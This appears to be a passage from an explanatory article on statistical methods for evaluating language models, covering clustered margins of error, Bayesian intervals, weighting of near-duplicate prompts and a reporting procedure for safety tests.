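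A test with no failures also leaves ρ unknown. The outcomes don't vary, so the tester can't calculate a correlation from them, and the clustered standard error is zero. The tester has to take ρ from other models or tests, or use the cautious value of 1.

The same problem arises when a tester samples several responses to each prompt. Kaur cites the model card for Claude 2, an older Anthropic model, which reports harmful responses to four of 328 prompts after sampling five responses to each. That gives an interval of 0.33 to 3.09 percent for the share of prompts that draw a harmful response. Users receive individual responses, though, and the card doesn't report how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful. Each of the four prompts could have drawn one to five harmful responses, so the share of harmful responses is between 0.24 and 1.2 percent.

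A bound on the failure rate applies only to prompts like those in the test. Kaur points out that a test with no failures sets no limit on the failure rate in real use unless the tester can justify a link between the test prompts and those in real use. If the test contains only direct English instructions, the bound doesn't cover questions or translations, however many instructions the model refused.

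### Thousands of questions from 118 rules

The clearest published example of this correction comes from outside safety testing. *DiagnosticIQ* (De Silva, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on choosing repairs for industrial equipment such as boilers and chillers. Software turned 118 rules written by engineers into 6,690 multiple-choice questions by varying the fault conditions and the answer options. Questions from the same rule aren't paraphrases of each other, but a model that recognises the rule may get most of them right.

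De Silva and colleagues analysed the 5,180 questions that ask for the most relevant action, about 44 per rule. They report an average correlation within rules of 0.896, which gives a design effect of about 40 and an effective sample size of about 130. For a model with 75 percent accuracy, the margin of error grows from 1.2 to about 7.5 points.

They also calculated the margin directly, by treating each model's accuracy on a rule as a single observation. This margin averaged 4.1 points, only 3.2 times as wide as the ordinary one. They describe the sixfold figure as a looser bound, but the gap suggests that the correlation is too high. If it were near 0.9, a model would get nearly all or nearly none of the questions right for most rules. But only 7.3 percent of the results for a model on a rule were exactly 0 or 100 percent, and the standard deviation of accuracy across rules averaged 0.222.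 A correlation of about 0.25 would fit both that spread and the narrower margin, and would make the effective sample size roughly 450, still less than a tenth of the nominal number.

Correcting for related prompts changes how much a reader can conclude from the ranking. Claude Opus 4.6 came first, and a rating system that resampled individual questions put it clearly ahead of GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. But when De Silva and colleagues compared the top two models rule by rule, the p-value was 0.51, meaning that equally good models would show a gap at least this large about half the time. No pair among the four closest models differed significantly.

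### Tests with few groups

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, argue that these standard errors are unreliable for small tests. Testers usually turn a standard error into an interval using the central limit theorem (CLT), under which the average of many independent values approximately follows a bell curve. With few values, the approximation can be poor.

One study simulated tests with 3, 10, 30 or 100 questions and a known true score, then checked how often each method's interval contained that score. With 100 independent questions, the usual 95 percent interval contained it only 92.5 percent of the time. When the questions came in groups, both the usual and the clustered intervals were too narrow on small tests. Both also shrink to zero width if a model gets everything right or everything wrong, which is common in safety tests.

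Their alternative is a Bayesian model, which starts with a range of plausible values and updates it with the results:

- The overall success rate θ can initially be anything from 0 to 1, with equal probability.
- A second number, d, controls how similar the groups are to each other.
- Each group has its own success rate, drawn from a beta distribution with mean θ. The correlation within groups is 1/(1 + d).
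- Each response succeeds or fails at its group's rate.

A program draws thousands of values of θ and d, weights each pair by how well it explains the results, and reports the range containing the middle 95 percent of the weighted θ values. Of the methods Bowyer and colleagues compared on grouped questions, only this one gave intervals with the right coverage at every test size.

That comparison favoured the Bayesian method, because the simulated results came from the same model that the method assumes. Bowyer and colleagues also simulated results under different assumptions, and the Bayesian intervals generally did no worse than the usual ones. After a clean result, the data contain almost no information about d, so the starting assumptions still matter. The assumed distribution for d gives even odds that the correlation is above 0.59. A tester who reports this interval could add the bound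 for ρ = 1 as a check.

There is no fixed number of groups above which the simpler methods are safe. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026), a test of cultural values in language models, cites a common minimum of about 50. For tests above that size with a reasonable number of failures, *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) provides a free software library that estimates the interval by resampling whole groups. Resampling doesn't help when a test has no failures, because the new samples will have none either.

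Didenko and colleagues also cite an argument that whether to cluster depends on how the researcher drew the sample, not on correlation alone. If a builder chooses 200 intents and writes five wordings of each, the intents are the sample and the tester should cluster by intent. In a random sample of real users' prompts, near-duplicates reflect how often people make a request, so a tester who wants the failure rate in ordinary use should count each one in full.

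### Weighting each group equally

Clustered standard errors correct the margin of error but leave the average unchanged. A tester can keep repeated requests from dominating the average by calculating the failure rate within each group of related prompts and then averaging those rates. Unlike keeping one random prompt per group, this method gives a result that doesn't vary with which prompt is picked.

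Giving every group equal weight doesn't always produce a more precise average than giving every prompt equal weight. The table gives the effective sample size of each average for a test of 500 prompts, made up of 50 groups of one prompt and 50 groups of nine.

| Correlation within groups | Each prompt counts equally | Each group counts equally |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500 | 180 |
| 0.5 | 109 | 129 |
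| 1 | 61 | 100 |

Weighting every group equally wastes most of the information in the large groups if the prompts within a group behave independently, while weighting every prompt equally lets the large groups add noise if their prompts behave alike.

A tester can apply equal weighting at several levels. De Silva and colleagues averaged scores across the questions within each rule, then across the rules for each type of equipment, and then across the types. This lowered Gemini 3.1 Pro's score from 76.6 to 72.0 percent and GPT-5.4's from 75.3 to 73.5 percent, which moved GPT-5.4 from third place to second and Gemini 3.1 Pro from second to third.

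### Corrections based on similarity

Equal weighting requires definite groups. Other corrections use the similarity scores directly, so prompts that are somewhat alike count as partly redundant. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, use one such formula to discount near-copies among successful attacks on language models:

effective sample size = (Σ w_u)² / Σ w_u w_v R_uv

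Each item u has a weight w_u, and R_uv is the similarity between items u and v, with R_uu = 1. The sum in the denominator runs over all pairs, including each item with itself. The formula reduces to the one based on the design effect when all weights are 1, all groups are the same size, and R is ρ between different items in the same group and 0 between items in different groups.

The result is only as good as the similarity score. Timm and colleagues use the Jaccard overlap of the techniques in each attack. The same measure gives poor results when applied to word pairs in the membership prompts. With the overlaps calculated earlier, "cancel" and "library" count as only 1.33 prompts although they are separate requests, while "cancel" and "end" count as 1.89 although they have the same intent. Correlation between outcomes also depends on the model under test, so it can differ from the similarity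 between prompts.

Lin and Lin (2026), in *Balance of Benchmarks*, use similarity to set weights. They rank models by combining scores from 148 benchmarks, some of which closely resemble each other. The weight of benchmark i is

weight_i = 1 / Σ_j exp(−d_ij² / 2h²)

where d_ij is the distance between the embeddings of two benchmarks' descriptions, and h sets how close two benchmarks must be to share weight. An isolated benchmark has a weight of 1. A benchmark with four exact copies shares that weight with them, so each of the five gets 0.2. There is no threshold, though h plays much the same role.

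To test the weights, Lin and Lin added four copies of one benchmark, refitted the ranking, and measured how far the models moved. Across eight benchmarks, the average shift was 1.95 places with equal weights and 0.63 with the new weights. When the copies' descriptions were reworded, the average shift with the new weights was 0.96. They also tried sorting the benchmarks into definite groups and sharing the weight within each group. At a fixed h, this gave an average shift of 0.88 places for exact copies and 1.44 for reworded ones, so the new, gradual weights were more stable on average.

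The advantage disappeared when few models had scores for the copies. With only a quarter of the models scored on the original also scored on the copies, the average shift was 0.76 places with the new weights and 0.68 with equal weights. This happened because a model scored only on the original gets just a fifth of the weight intended for the group. Lin and Lin solved this by calculating each model's weights from only the benchmarks it has scores for, which reduced the shift to 0.15 places. A safety tester would face the same problem if a provider blocked some prompts before they reached the model, and could solve it similarly by averaging over the responses received in each group.

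Weights that kept repeats from moving a ranking didn't make the ranking noticeably more accurate. Lin and Lin tested how well each ranking predicted results on held-out benchmarks, and the new weights did about as well as equal weights.

When a similarity score is wrong, down-weighting does less harm than deletion. If a filter treats a request and its opposite as duplicates, it deletes one of them. Weighting would keep both at half their influence, and a tester who noticed the mistake could recalculate the model's score without running the model again.

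### Extending a label to near-duplicates

Builders can also save labelling work without deleting near-duplicates. *Overview of the TREC 2022 Deep Learning Track* (Craswell, Mitra and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition between search systems in which human judges decide whether each passage answers a query. The collection had grown to 138 million passages, and a year earlier the judges had run out of budget before finding a reasonably complete set of relevant passages.

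In 2022, the organisers grouped near-duplicate passages and had judges label one from each group. They kept the others in the collection and gave them the same label, so a search system got credit for finding any copy of a relevant passage. If the organisers had deleted the copies, the systems would have searched a collection with fewer near-duplicates than the real one.

Craswell and colleagues are more confident in the 2022 test than in the one before it. But they also changed how they chose the queries and stopped judging whole documents separately, so the improvement may not come from how they handled near-duplicates.

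Extending a label to near-duplicates is reasonable for search because relevance depends on the text, and near-identical passages usually answer the same query. The builder of a safety test could similarly extend a label that describes the prompt, such as its policy area, once someone has confirmed that the prompts in the group share a single intent. Labels for responses are different, because testing one wording and assuming the same response to the others would make every consistency score perfect, regardless of how the model actually behaves.

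### A reporting procedure

These methods can be combined into a procedure that keeps every wording and still corrects for repeats.

1. Group the prompts with a fairly low similarity threshold and give each prompt a group label. Delete only exact copies.
2. Read every group that has more than one prompt, and split any group that mixes intents. For a dataset too large to read in full, check a random sample of groups and report the share that needed splitting.
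3. Run the model on every prompt and report the average with each group weighted equally. Give the number of prompts, the number of groups and a clustered margin of error. If there are few groups or hardly any failures, use the Bayesian interval instead.
4. Report the any-wording failure rate and pairwise agreement, along with the number of wordings per group. If group sizes differ, calculate the any-wording failure rate for the same number of randomly chosen wordings in each group, and state how many groups have at least two.
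5. Repeat the calculations at several thresholds, checking any new merges by hand.

The last step requires no new responses, because only the group labels change. The choice of threshold matters little if the scores barely change between thresholds, but readers need to see the whole range if the scores change by more than their margins of error.

To compare two models, the tester should calculate the difference between their scores within each group and then average the differences. This removes much of the noise added by requests that are harder for most models.

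Keeping every wording makes a test more expensive. The table gives the cost for 200 intents, with one response per prompt and one judge model call per response.

| Wordings per intent | Responses | Total model calls | Effective sample size at ρ = 0.5 | Effective sample size at ρ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 400 | 200 | 200 |
| 3 | 600 | 1,200 | 300 | 214 |
| 5 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 333 | 217 |

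The tester can reuse the additional wordings for every model, so they only need to be written once. If a language model writes each one and another checks its meaning, three wordings per intent require 800 further calls and five require 1,600, or more if some fail the check.

Additional wordings improve the precision of the average less than additional intents do. Instead of running 200 intents in three wordings each, a tester could run 600 intents in one wording each and have an effective sample size of 600, but could not measure consistency. Three wordings may be a sensible compromise, since three of the five forms in Zhou and colleagues' study revealed 85 percent of the failures. A tester with less money could run every intent in one wording and a random subset in three or five, then report consistency scores for that subset only.
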